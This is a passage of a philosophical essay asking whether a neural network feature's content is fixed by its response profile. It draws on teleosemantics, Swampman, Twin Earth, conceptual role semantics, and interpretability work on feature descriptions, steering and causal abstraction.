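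An advantage of the proposal is that we can check it without knowing the feature's history. It suits language models especially well, because we can compare a predicted word with the next word in the text. An image classifier's output is harder to judge because it is only a high number on one output unit. That number is a false prediction only if the unit represents horses, so we also need to know what gives the output its content.

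Predictions also depend on many features at once. Suppose a horse feature and a brown feature together produce the prediction "brown horse", but the animal is a black and white cow. Both features are wrong, but the prediction would also have failed for a black and white horse, when only the brown feature would have been wrong. The philosopher David Papineau has a similar problem with beliefs, whose truth he explains by the success of the actions they lead to. Someone who goes to the fridge for food relies on beliefs about both where the fridge is and what is in it. Papineau suggests comparing different sets of beliefs that share a member, and one could do the same with features. There would still be a problem if a later layer detected the cow's horns and cancelled the horse feature's effect. The horse feature would not count as wrong because there would be no bad prediction, though it seems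 more natural to say that it was wrong and the later layer corrected it.

### What gradient descent selects

Teleosemantics applies to trained networks only if training gives their parts functions. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) classifies gradient descent as selection on a network's weights, while conceding that, unlike mutations, the changes aren't random. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) compares the random starting weights to variation in a population and says that training strengthens the useful patterns among them. The comparison is loose, because there is only one network and it doesn't reproduce. But some philosophers count learning as a source of functions, so teleosemantics doesn't require training to closely resemble evolution.

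Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply this kind of theory to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. In their summary, a state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have selected it for carrying that information. They think some language models meet this condition, particularly those trained further on human judgements of their answers.

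Others doubt that such training connects a model to the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World* argues that features in a model trained only to predict text represent which words occur together, and that later training redirects them towards human beliefs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects that teleosemantics became credible as an account of organisms selected for things like feeding and fleeing, while the selection of language models gets its connection to the world from human raters. These objections change what a feature's response should be measured against, but they don't make the response profile the standard. If a horse feature has the function of predicting words, for example, responding to a false sentence about horses may not be a mistake.

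It is also unclear whether training selects single features or only whole networks. One commenter on the dialogue points out that a network could recognise objects perfectly with components for things like "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", if it combined them in the right way. In a simpler version, the output is "horse" only if two features, *f* and *g*, are both active:

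| Picture | *f* | *g* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | active | active | horse |
| Submarine | active | inactive | not a horse |
| Tarantula leg | inactive | active | not a horse |

The output is always right, so training has nothing to correct. The error would rise if *f* stopped responding to horses or began responding to tarantula legs, but not if it stopped responding to submarines. We therefore can't tell from the training history whether *f* represents horses and responds to submarines by mistake, or represents both.

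Parts of a network can still have functions. Natural selection also acts on whole animals, and hearts have a function because animals with better hearts did better. Gradient descent is more fine-grained, since it calculates how each weight affects the error, although the result depends on all the other weights. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) offers some evidence that training also selects among features. The first 1% of training appears to largely determine which features survive, and the rest mostly adjusts their directions. The surviving features tend to be active in many contexts, but surviving because it is often active doesn't give a feature the function of tracking horses.

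The commenters also object that if the training data never included a cow at night, nothing selected against the response to it. One of them suggests using future selection instead, so that a response is a mistake if later experience will remove it. But then a network that engineers delete before training it further has no standard of correctness. If we ask instead what further training would do, we again have to know what labels it would use.

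### Swampman and a network assembled by chance

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp collide by accident and form an exact physical replica of him. The replica, known as *Swampman*, talks and behaves just as Davidson would. But Swampman has no evolutionary history and has learned nothing, so on standard versions of teleosemantics his brain states have no functions and represent nothing. Many people find this hard to believe. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* treats the case as a challenge mainly to versions that require every function to come from natural selection.

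In the corresponding case for networks, a program writes random numbers that happen to match the weights of a trained horse classifier. For a network with only 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, the chance of a match is one in 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰. The random network would have the same activations as the trained one for every input, but its horse feature would have no training history and, according to the theory, no content. An ordinary copy of the trained network differs because its weights derive from the original's training.

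Millikan and Neander reply that intuition is a poor guide here. Water is H₂O, so there couldn't be water without H₂O, though in 1700 it was natural to think there could. Having a certain history might likewise be part of the nature of representation. Papineau replies instead that teleosemantics concerns what representation is in the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman is not a counterexample. This is less convincing, since a theory of what representation consists in should also apply to possible cases.

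Other philosophers define functions without appealing to history. For Bence Nanay, a trait has a function roughly if performing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's eyes would have the function of seeing. One could similarly say that the chance-assembled network has a function once somebody uses it to sort pictures of horses.

Swampman is hard to dismiss partly because he seems to be conscious. If it seems to him that there is something red, he apparently represents something red. A small image classifier doesn't seem to be conscious, so it is easier to accept that one assembled by chance represents nothing. Still, researchers could explain its outputs by its horse feature just as well as they could in the trained network. A defender of the response-pattern thesis can reasonably say that history adds nothing to that explanation.

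### Identical weights with different histories

The following case doesn't depend on whether Swampman represents anything, because both networks in it have been trained. Networks P and Q have the same design and starting weights. P's annotators mark pictures that show a horse, while Q's mark pictures that show either a horse at any time or a cow at night. Both networks receive the same daylight pictures. Each also receives 100 night pictures in which only a dark outline is visible, and the pixels are identical in all of them. The annotators know which animal was there because they were present when the pictures were taken.

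| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Night pictures marked "yes" | 80 horses | 50 horses and 30 cows |
| Night pictures marked "no" | 20 cows | 20 bushes |
| Estimate for the dark outline | 80% | 80% |
| Response to a cow at night | mistaken | correct |

If the pictures come in the same order, the computers receive the same numbers, so training produces the same weights and the response profiles match for every possible input. But during training, P's feature reduced the error when a horse was present, while Q's reduced it when a horse or a cow was present. If that history determines what counts as a correct response, the two features differ in content despite their matching profiles, and the response-pattern thesis is false even with all possible inputs in *S*.

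The conclusion doesn't depend on every detail of Millikan's theory. By Dretske's strict definition, P's feature indicates "horse or cow" in the dark and Q's indicates "horse, cow or bush", so they still differ. On Neander's theory, both features might represent only the outline, and the pair would not be a counterexample. But a copy of either network assembled by chance would be a counterexample, because its feature would have the same response profile as the original's but, on her theory, no content.

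A defender of the thesis can answer that training history only helps us guess which response profile matters. When we learn how P's annotators marked the pictures, we realise that the feature would stop responding to cows if the pictures were clearer and training continued. On this view, that corrected profile makes the feature the concept of a horse, and the training records are only evidence of the profile. Q's corrected profile includes cows at night, so the view classifies both cases correctly.

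But the two features' corrected profiles differ only because we suppose that each network's annotators will keep labelling as before, not because of anything in the features' present responses. If Q's annotators trained P further, P's feature would keep responding to cows at night, but that wouldn't show that its earlier response had been right. The defender has to explain why P's own annotators set the standard, and the obvious explanation is that they trained it.

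The defender can instead individuate concepts by their actual response profiles and deny that the annotators set the standard, as with the colour chips. That isn't absurd for a simple classifier, but it implies that a feature in any network can be wrong only by an external standard.

It would also help the defender if different histories nearly always left different responses, because cases like P and Q would then be very rare. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) gives this some support. In 20 experiments, pairs of networks started with different training and then continued on the same data. Most pairs came to behave alike, but their internal responses still differed according to their early training, and in a longer test the difference lasted through 50,000 further updates. But a single pair like P and Q would refute a claim about what content consists in,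 however rare such pairs are. And because the networks finished on the same data and behaved alike, the remaining differences may reflect what each network learned first without affecting what its features represent.

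## Different concepts with the same responses, and the role of use

Networks P and Q needed carefully arranged training to have matching responses but different contents. Philosophers have simpler examples of pairs of concepts that seem to differ although the same things prompt both. For some of these pairs, testing more inputs would reveal one that prompts different responses. For the rest, the usual suggestion is to distinguish the concepts by what happens after a feature becomes active.

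### Rabbits, hearts and water

In *Word and Object*, Quine imagines a linguist who hears someone say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached rabbit part", such as a leg still on the rabbit. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also such a part, and nobody can point to one without pointing to the other. "Gavagai" would have the same stimulus meaning on either translation, so seeing more rabbits won't help the linguist choose.

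Another of Quine's pairs is "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys". Philosophers usually suppose, for the sake of the example, that every animal with one has the other. The two phrases are then *coextensive*, which means they apply to exactly the same things. They still differ in meaning, since someone could know that an animal has a heart and wonder whether it has kidneys.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam describes a third case in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical formula, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew these formulas, so a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth would have applied "water" to the same samples. Putnam argues that the man's word nevertheless referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ.

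The concepts "has a heart" and "has kidneys" apply to the same animals, but this is the least troublesome case for the response-pattern thesis, because an input can show only part of an animal. A chest scan can show the heart without the kidneys, so it would activate a heart feature but not a kidney feature. The two features therefore have different response profiles.

No picture can show a rabbit without showing an undetached part of one. If one feature represents rabbits and another represents undetached rabbit parts, and neither makes mistakes, their response profiles match on all possible inputs. Quine would not have counted this against the thesis, because he thought there was no fact about which translation is right. If there isn't, the two features don't differ in content either.

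Suppose engineers on Earth and Twin Earth train the same network on photographs with identical pixels. Like P and Q, the two networks end up with identical weights, so they respond alike to every input, including laboratory readings that could distinguish the two planets' liquids. If Putnam is right, their "water" features still represent different liquids.

### A camel on sand

Different concepts are coextensive within a dataset much more often than they are in the world. The classifier that recognised wolves by the snow is a real example. A small calculation shows how training can produce such a feature.

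Suppose that all the camels in a classifier's training pictures stand on sand, and no other picture contains any. A feature receives two numbers, *s* for a camel-like shape and *b* for sand. Its activation is

z = w₁s + w₂b

and training should make it 1 for camels and 0 for everything else. Sand fills most of each camel picture, so it gives a stronger signal than the shape, with *b* = 3 and *s* = 1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so w₂ always changes three times as much as w₁. If both start at 0, training ends with w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3.

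| Picture | *s* | *b* | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camel on sand | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Car in a city | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Camel in a meadow | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Empty beach | 0 | 3 | 0.9 |

Sand accounts for nine tenths of the feature's activation, although nobody labelled anything "sand". On the training pictures, the feature has exactly the same response profile as one that responds only to the camel's shape. The two respond differently to a camel in a meadow, so the case refutes the thesis only if *S* contains nothing but training pictures. Researchers can also make such pictures by cutting the camels out and pasting them onto other backgrounds.

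### Conceptual role semantics

People use the concept of a heart differently from the concept of kidneys. Someone who learns that an animal has a heart can infer that something pumps its blood, while someone who learns that it has kidneys can infer that it produces urine. According to *conceptual role semantics*, a form of functionalism about content that Gilbert Harman and Ned Block defended in the 1980s, these differences make the concepts distinct. It holds that a concept gets its content from its role in thought, which includes what leads people to apply it, what they infer from it and what they do as a result.

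The theory can distinguish some concepts even when they have the same responses to every input. Suppose a network receives complete drawings of shapes with straight sides. One feature is active when a shape has three sides, and another when it has three corners. These shapes have three sides exactly when they have three corners, so the two features respond identically to every possible drawing. But if the network uses the first feature to estimate the length of the outline and the second to estimate the size of the angles, the features have different roles.

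Use may also help with "gavagai". If a network counts gavagai and answers 2 for two whole rabbits, it seems to be counting rabbits, since two rabbits have many more than two parts. Quine anticipated this argument and replied that the linguist can translate the number words differently too, so that "two gavagai" means something like "parts of two rabbits". For a network, the counting argument works only if somebody has already settled what the output 2 means. Engineers usually have, but then their intentions provide some of the content.

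| Pair of concepts | Would more inputs separate them? | Would use inside the network? |
|---|---|---|
| Heart and kidneys | Yes, such as a scan of the chest | Yes |
| Camel and sand | Yes, such as a camel in a meadow | No, if both features lead to the answer "camel" |
| Three sides and three corners | No | Yes |
| Rabbit and undetached rabbit part | No | Only if the outputs already have a definite meaning |
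| Water and XYZ | No | No |

In the camel example, a feature's use is a worse guide to its concept than the inputs that activate it. A sand feature and a camel feature could have the same effect on the output, and someone who looked only at that effect would label them both "camel", even though different inputs activate them.

### Adding reference to role

Twin Earth is the hardest case for conceptual role semantics, because the two networks have the same weights and so the same connections and effects. *Two-factor* theories, such as Block's, accept that a concept's role inside the system is the same on both planets. They add a second factor, reference, which is the thing in the world that the concept is about, and this differs between the planets. Harman instead extended the role beyond the head to the objects that people perceive and act on, so the concepts of the man on Earth and his double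 have different roles because one drinks H₂O and the other XYZ.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, calls roles of Harman's kind "long-armed" and reports Block's argument that they collapse into a two-factor theory, because one can always divide a long-armed role into a part inside the system and a part outside it. Harding also describes how the debate has resumed over language models. Some researchers think that roles inside a model could give its states meaning, while others, such as Coelho Mollo and Millière, assume that roles alone can't provide reference.

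Fodor and Lepore ask why the two factors, role and reference, match. If they are independent, a state could apparently have the role of the thought that 4 is a prime number while being about water. A two-factor theorist has to explain why this never happens, and the natural explanation is that one factor helps determine the other. For instance, a feature might refer to dogs partly because dogs activate it. Responses would then contribute to both factors, though on Twin Earth they still would not settle what the feature refers to.

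### Two units with the same activations

One can isolate the effect of use by holding the responses fixed. Let units *f* and *g* have the same incoming weights, so that they have the same activation for every possible input, including static. The network then calculates

output = 0 × *f* + 2 × *g* − 3

and answers "dog" if the output is above 0. Setting each unit's activation by hand gives these results:

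| Picture | *f* | *g* | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 4 | 5 | dog |
| Dog, with *f* set to 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | dog |
| Dog, with *g* set to 0 | 4 | 0 | −3 | not a dog |
| Car | 0 | 0 | −3 | not a dog |
| Car, with *f* set to 4 | 4 | 0 | −3 | not a dog |
| Car, with *g* set to 4 | 0 | 4 | 5 | dog |

The thesis implies that *f* and *g* have the same content, even though *g* explains why the network answers "dog" and *f* explains none of the network's behavior.

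Researchers would disagree about whether *f* represents anything. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three conceptions of representation in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy. Under the loosest, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so *f* represents dogs just as *g* does. Under the second, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a format that later stages could use. *f* meets this condition too, since a later layer would only need a nonzero weight to use it. The third requires that the information actually be used, which is true only of *g*. Baker and colleagues don't consider any of the three more correct, because each suits a different kind of research.

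They do identify weaknesses in the loosest conception. A neuron in the visual cortex that responds to edges carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a piece of texture, so on this conception it represents all three. The conception also does not allow for error. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image will reach in the wrong direction, but his visual states carry as much information about the scene as before.

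A defender of the thesis can reply that use determines whether a content has any effect, but not what the content is, just as an unopened letter still means something. This is a good reply for *f*, especially if *f* used to have an effect. Training can't shape the incoming weights of a unit whose outgoing weights are zero, because the update to the incoming weights is proportional to the outgoing ones. So either somebody copied *g*'s incoming weights to *f*, or *f* was connected to the output during training and disconnected later. In the second case, teleosemantics could also allow *f* to keep its content, much as a stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood.

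The reply is less convincing when both units have a use. Suppose a camera network in a road tunnel has two units with identical activations, both high when the air looks smoky. One turns on the sprinklers and the other lowers the speed limit. If a lorry fills the tunnel with exhaust, the sprinklers come on when they shouldn't, but lowering the speed limit is right because drivers can't see. If the first unit represents fire and the second represents poor visibility, only the first has made a mistake. But the defender can say that both units correctly represent smoky air and that the mistake was to connect smoky air to the sprinklers. Both descriptions fit everything the network does, so the case refutes the thesis only for someone who already thinks that use helps determine content.

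### Describing features by their outputs

Features in real language models can have effects that one wouldn't guess from the texts that activate them. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared three ways of describing about 12,000 autoencoder features and neurons from four language models. In each case GPT-4o mini wrote the description, but it received different evidence:

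| Method | Evidence for the description |
|---|---|
| MaxAct | Texts that activate the feature most strongly |
| VocabProj | Tokens that the feature's direction favours or disfavours most, according to the model's output weights |
| TokenChange | Tokens whose scores change most when researchers boost the feature |

They tested every description in two ways. For the input test, another model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation than the other five. For the output test, the researchers boosted the feature while the language model continued prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. A judge read the description and tried to pick which of the three sets of texts came from the described feature, so guessing would succeed a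 third of the time.

MaxAct did better on the input test, and the other two methods did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Descriptions that combined the methods usually did best on both. For example, one feature is active mainly in sentences about business competition, but boosting it makes the model write about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

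Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 features by hand:

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| They cover different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| The output description is more general | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

The descriptions included had all passed both tests, so these aren't simply bad descriptions. However, the results don't directly contradict the response-pattern thesis, because they compare a single feature's responses with its own effects. A counterexample would need two features with the same responses and different effects. We should also expect what activates a feature to differ from what it promotes in a model that predicts the next word. A feature that is active on "peanut" may well promote "butter" without representing butter.

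Dead features, which no text in the researchers' dataset activates, are a harder case for the thesis. They made up as many as 29% of the features in some of the autoencoders for Gemma 2, a model from Google. If *S* is the dataset, all dead features have the same response profile, an activation of 0 on every input, and therefore the same content. But boosting them can have different effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output descriptions to write new prompts, which activated 62% of the dead features from the model's residual stream and 9% of those from its MLP layers. A larger *S* would therefore separate many of them, though it was looking at the outputs that helped the researchers find the missing inputs.

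### Choosing features for steering

*Steering* means changing a model's activations to influence what it writes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that researchers often choose the wrong features to steer with because they look at what activates a feature and not at how it affects the model's output.

They took 100 random autoencoder features from each layer of two sizes of Gemma 2, or 6,800 in total. For each feature, they used the model's output weights to list the 20 tokens that its direction favours most. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. If 15 of 20 such tokens are on it, the score is 0.75. For the *output score*, they boosted the feature while the model read "In my experience," and found the token from the list that the model then ranked highest. With *p* as that token's probability,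 *r* as its rank and |V| as the number of tokens in the vocabulary, they calculated

(1 − r / |V|) × p

and subtracted the value without the boost. A high score means that boosting the feature makes one of its listed tokens a likely next word.

In the first half of the layers, most features had high input scores but near-zero output scores. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both. A feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but boosting it moderately did nothing useful, and boosting it strongly made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and boosting it produced fluent sentences about hair.

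A feature with an input score of 0 can still have a clear pattern of responses. The hair feature, for example, might be active on words that often come just before "hair", and those words wouldn't be on its list. The two scores show whether the words that activate a feature, or the words that it makes likely, match the ones that its direction favours, so they don't separate features with responses from features with effects.

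Arad and colleagues then tested whether the output score helps with steering. Without a filter, the steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 words from the feature's list. With only features that scored at least 0.9, the average was 1.1 to 1.4. This is partly circular, because the same list defines the score and the success. AxBench, a benchmark for steering, is a better test, since it rates whether the text includes the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. The results for the larger Gemma model were:

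| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, Arad and colleagues' run without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's figures, but the filter raised the score by 86% in one layer and 21% in the other relative to their own unfiltered run. Asking the model for the concept still worked much better.

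Later work also indicates that responses are a poor basis for choosing which features to steer. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not consistently the best ones for producing it. A feature's layer isn't a reliable guide either. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), steering failed at every strength tested for 2.7% of the selected features in layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model and 46% in layer 36. This suggests that features in late layers can be hard to steer, even though Arad and colleagues found the highest output scores there.

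The response profile therefore leaves out something important for controlling a model. Whether it also leaves out part of the feature's content depends on what a feature must do to represent something.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property in a system that performs some task:

1. *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
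2. *Use*: the system uses that information to perform the task.
3. *Misrepresentation*: the activations can, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

She presents these as building blocks that most philosophical theories of representation share, not as a complete definition.

To test the first condition, researchers train a *probe*, a separate classifier that predicts the property from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain information about the property. But *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions the objection that correlations are easy to find and don't guarantee that the network specifically represents the property. A probe would predict dogs equally well from *f* and from *g*.

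For the second condition, Harding suggests removing the information and checking whether the system does worse at its task. In her example, BERT has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us." BERT should prefer "waves" to "wave" because "man" is singular. If it uses information about which nouns are singular, removing that information should make the two verbs about equally likely.

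It is difficult to remove only this information. The same activations may also carry the structure of the sentence, which BERT needs to connect the verb to "man" and not to "children". If the intervention damages that structure too, BERT may fail because of that damage instead. Researchers also don't know exactly how the later layers use the information. Harding therefore requires the intervention to make every plausible probe less certain about the property. A probe is plausible if it resembles how the later layers might use the information. This standard is demanding, and she leaves open which probes count as plausible.

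The third condition allows representations to explain failures. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that it represented "waltzes" as a verb, which makes sense only if its activations can misrepresent a word's part of speech. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits this condition, noting that a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce reliable success at a particular task.

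The two units have the same responses, but by these conditions *g* represents dogs and *f* represents nothing, since setting *f* to 0 never changes the output. Someone who holds the response-pattern thesis has to reject the use condition or restrict the thesis to features that satisfy it. Someone who restricts it still has to account for the two units in the tunnel, because both are in use.

### Causal abstraction

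Harding's conditions test one property at a time. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start from a whole algorithm and ask whether the network carries it out. Their example is a task psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and should answer yes if both pairs match, as with two diamonds and two smiling faces, or if neither pair does.

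A simple algorithm for this sets B₁ to 1 if the shapes match and 0 otherwise, sets B₂ the same way for the faces, and answers yes if B₁ = B₂. A network could calculate B₂ with two units. If each face is coded as 1 for smiling and 0 for frowning, one unit computes the first face minus the second, the other computes the second minus the first, and both replace negative results with 0. The faces match exactly when the two units have the same activation.

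To check that these units play the role of B₂, researchers can swap activations between inputs. They show the network two diamonds and two smiling faces, for which the answer is yes. Then they replace the activations of the two units with those from an input where one face smiles and the other frowns. In the algorithm, setting B₂ to 0 while B₁ stays at 1 changes the answer to no, so the network's answer should change in the same way. If the network and the algorithm agree for all such changes, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. In symbols,

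τ(Run(L after change *i*)) = Run(H after change ω(*i*))

where L is the network, H is the algorithm, τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates a change to the network into a change to the algorithm.

On this account, the two units' place in the whole process, between the faces and the answer, makes them represent that the faces match. All of Harding's conditions hold. The units carry the information, the answer depends on it, and if someone sets B₂ to 0 when both faces are smiling, the network misrepresents the faces and gives a wrong answer. An earlier study found the same algorithm in networks trained on the task, but only after rotating the activation space. In those networks, no group of single units corresponded to B₂.

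Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have contents. If the same network's inputs stood for coins instead of faces, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the two units would represent that the coins match. Causal role therefore determines what the units between the inputs and outputs represent only given what the inputs and outputs represent, which is why it can't distinguish water from XYZ.

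The translation τ raises a more technical problem. A circuit could first check whether the shapes match and then calculate the final answer directly from all four inputs, without checking the faces separately. But if the shapes match and the answer is yes, the faces must match too, so one can always recover B₂ from the other two values. If τ recovers B₂ this way, the circuit counts as carrying out the three-step algorithm, even though changing B₂ alone requires replacing whole parts of the circuit.

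Sutter and colleagues recently proved that this problem is general, as Geiger and colleagues discuss. If a network solves a task and meets some mild conditions, such as being large enough, then every algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction of the network under some translation. If any translation is allowed, causal role hardly restricts what the network represents.

Their answer is to prefer translations that help predict what the network will do with new inputs. If a child really compares the two pairs in separate steps, we can expect him to succeed when arrows replace the faces. A contrived translation gives no reason to expect this. They cite evidence that variables found with simple, linear translations help predict how language models behave on unfamiliar versions of a task.

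This is a sensible restriction, but it makes responses relevant again. Whether the units represent sameness in general or only sameness of faces depends on how they respond to other things, such as arrows and coins. On this account, then, what the units represent depends both on how they are used and on what activates them over a wide range of inputs.

### Whether use makes content holistic

Fodor and Lepore objected that Churchland's theory made every content depend on every other, and the objection applies to theories of use as well. A feature's effects depend on the weights in all the later layers. Suppose engineers train a classifier to recognise boats better, and this slightly changes a weight that carries the dog feature's activation forward. If any difference in effects is a difference in content, the classifier has lost its old concept of a dog, along with the old concept for every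 other feature whose effects changed slightly.

The response profile of a single feature has an advantage here, because nothing in the later layers can change it. But better boat recognition might also involve changes to the edge detectors in the first layer, which would alter the profiles of nearly all the features that depend on them.

Under causal abstraction, a feature's role leaves out most of the details, so a small change in the weights need not change the role. Causal abstraction also gives a cutoff for when the role has changed, which a similarity score could not. In the example with *f* and *g*, the weight on *g* was 2. If retraining lowers it to 1.9, the output for the dog picture falls from 5 to 4.6. Removing *g* still changes the answer to "not a dog", and adding it to the car picture still changes the answer to "dog", so *g* has the same role. If the weight falls to 0.7, the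 output is −0.2 and *g* no longer produces the answer, so its role has changed.

But which changes matter depends on how finely the algorithm describes the network. If its output variable is the network's confidence instead of its answer, the change from 2 to 1.9 matters. Harding would choose the level of detail according to the task, because her conditions always concern a system performing a particular task. *Representation in large language models* objects that this makes claims about representation less general, and so less useful as explanations.

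A two-factor theorist can accept that roles vary and hold that reference stays the same. This would answer the collateral information challenge, since the dog breeder and the novice refer to the same animals. But then role no longer determines whether they share a concept, at least in the sense of "concept" that matters for disagreement.

Engineers often remove a network's last layer and train a new one for another purpose. If a dog classifier became a system for choosing pet food adverts, *g* would have entirely different effects. Yet the natural explanation for why the old network was worth reusing is that *g* already represented dogs. This explanation is compatible with a theory that defines use by which information the later layers rely on, rather than by what they do with it. But *g* carries information about pets as well as dogs, and the adverts would work equally well with either.
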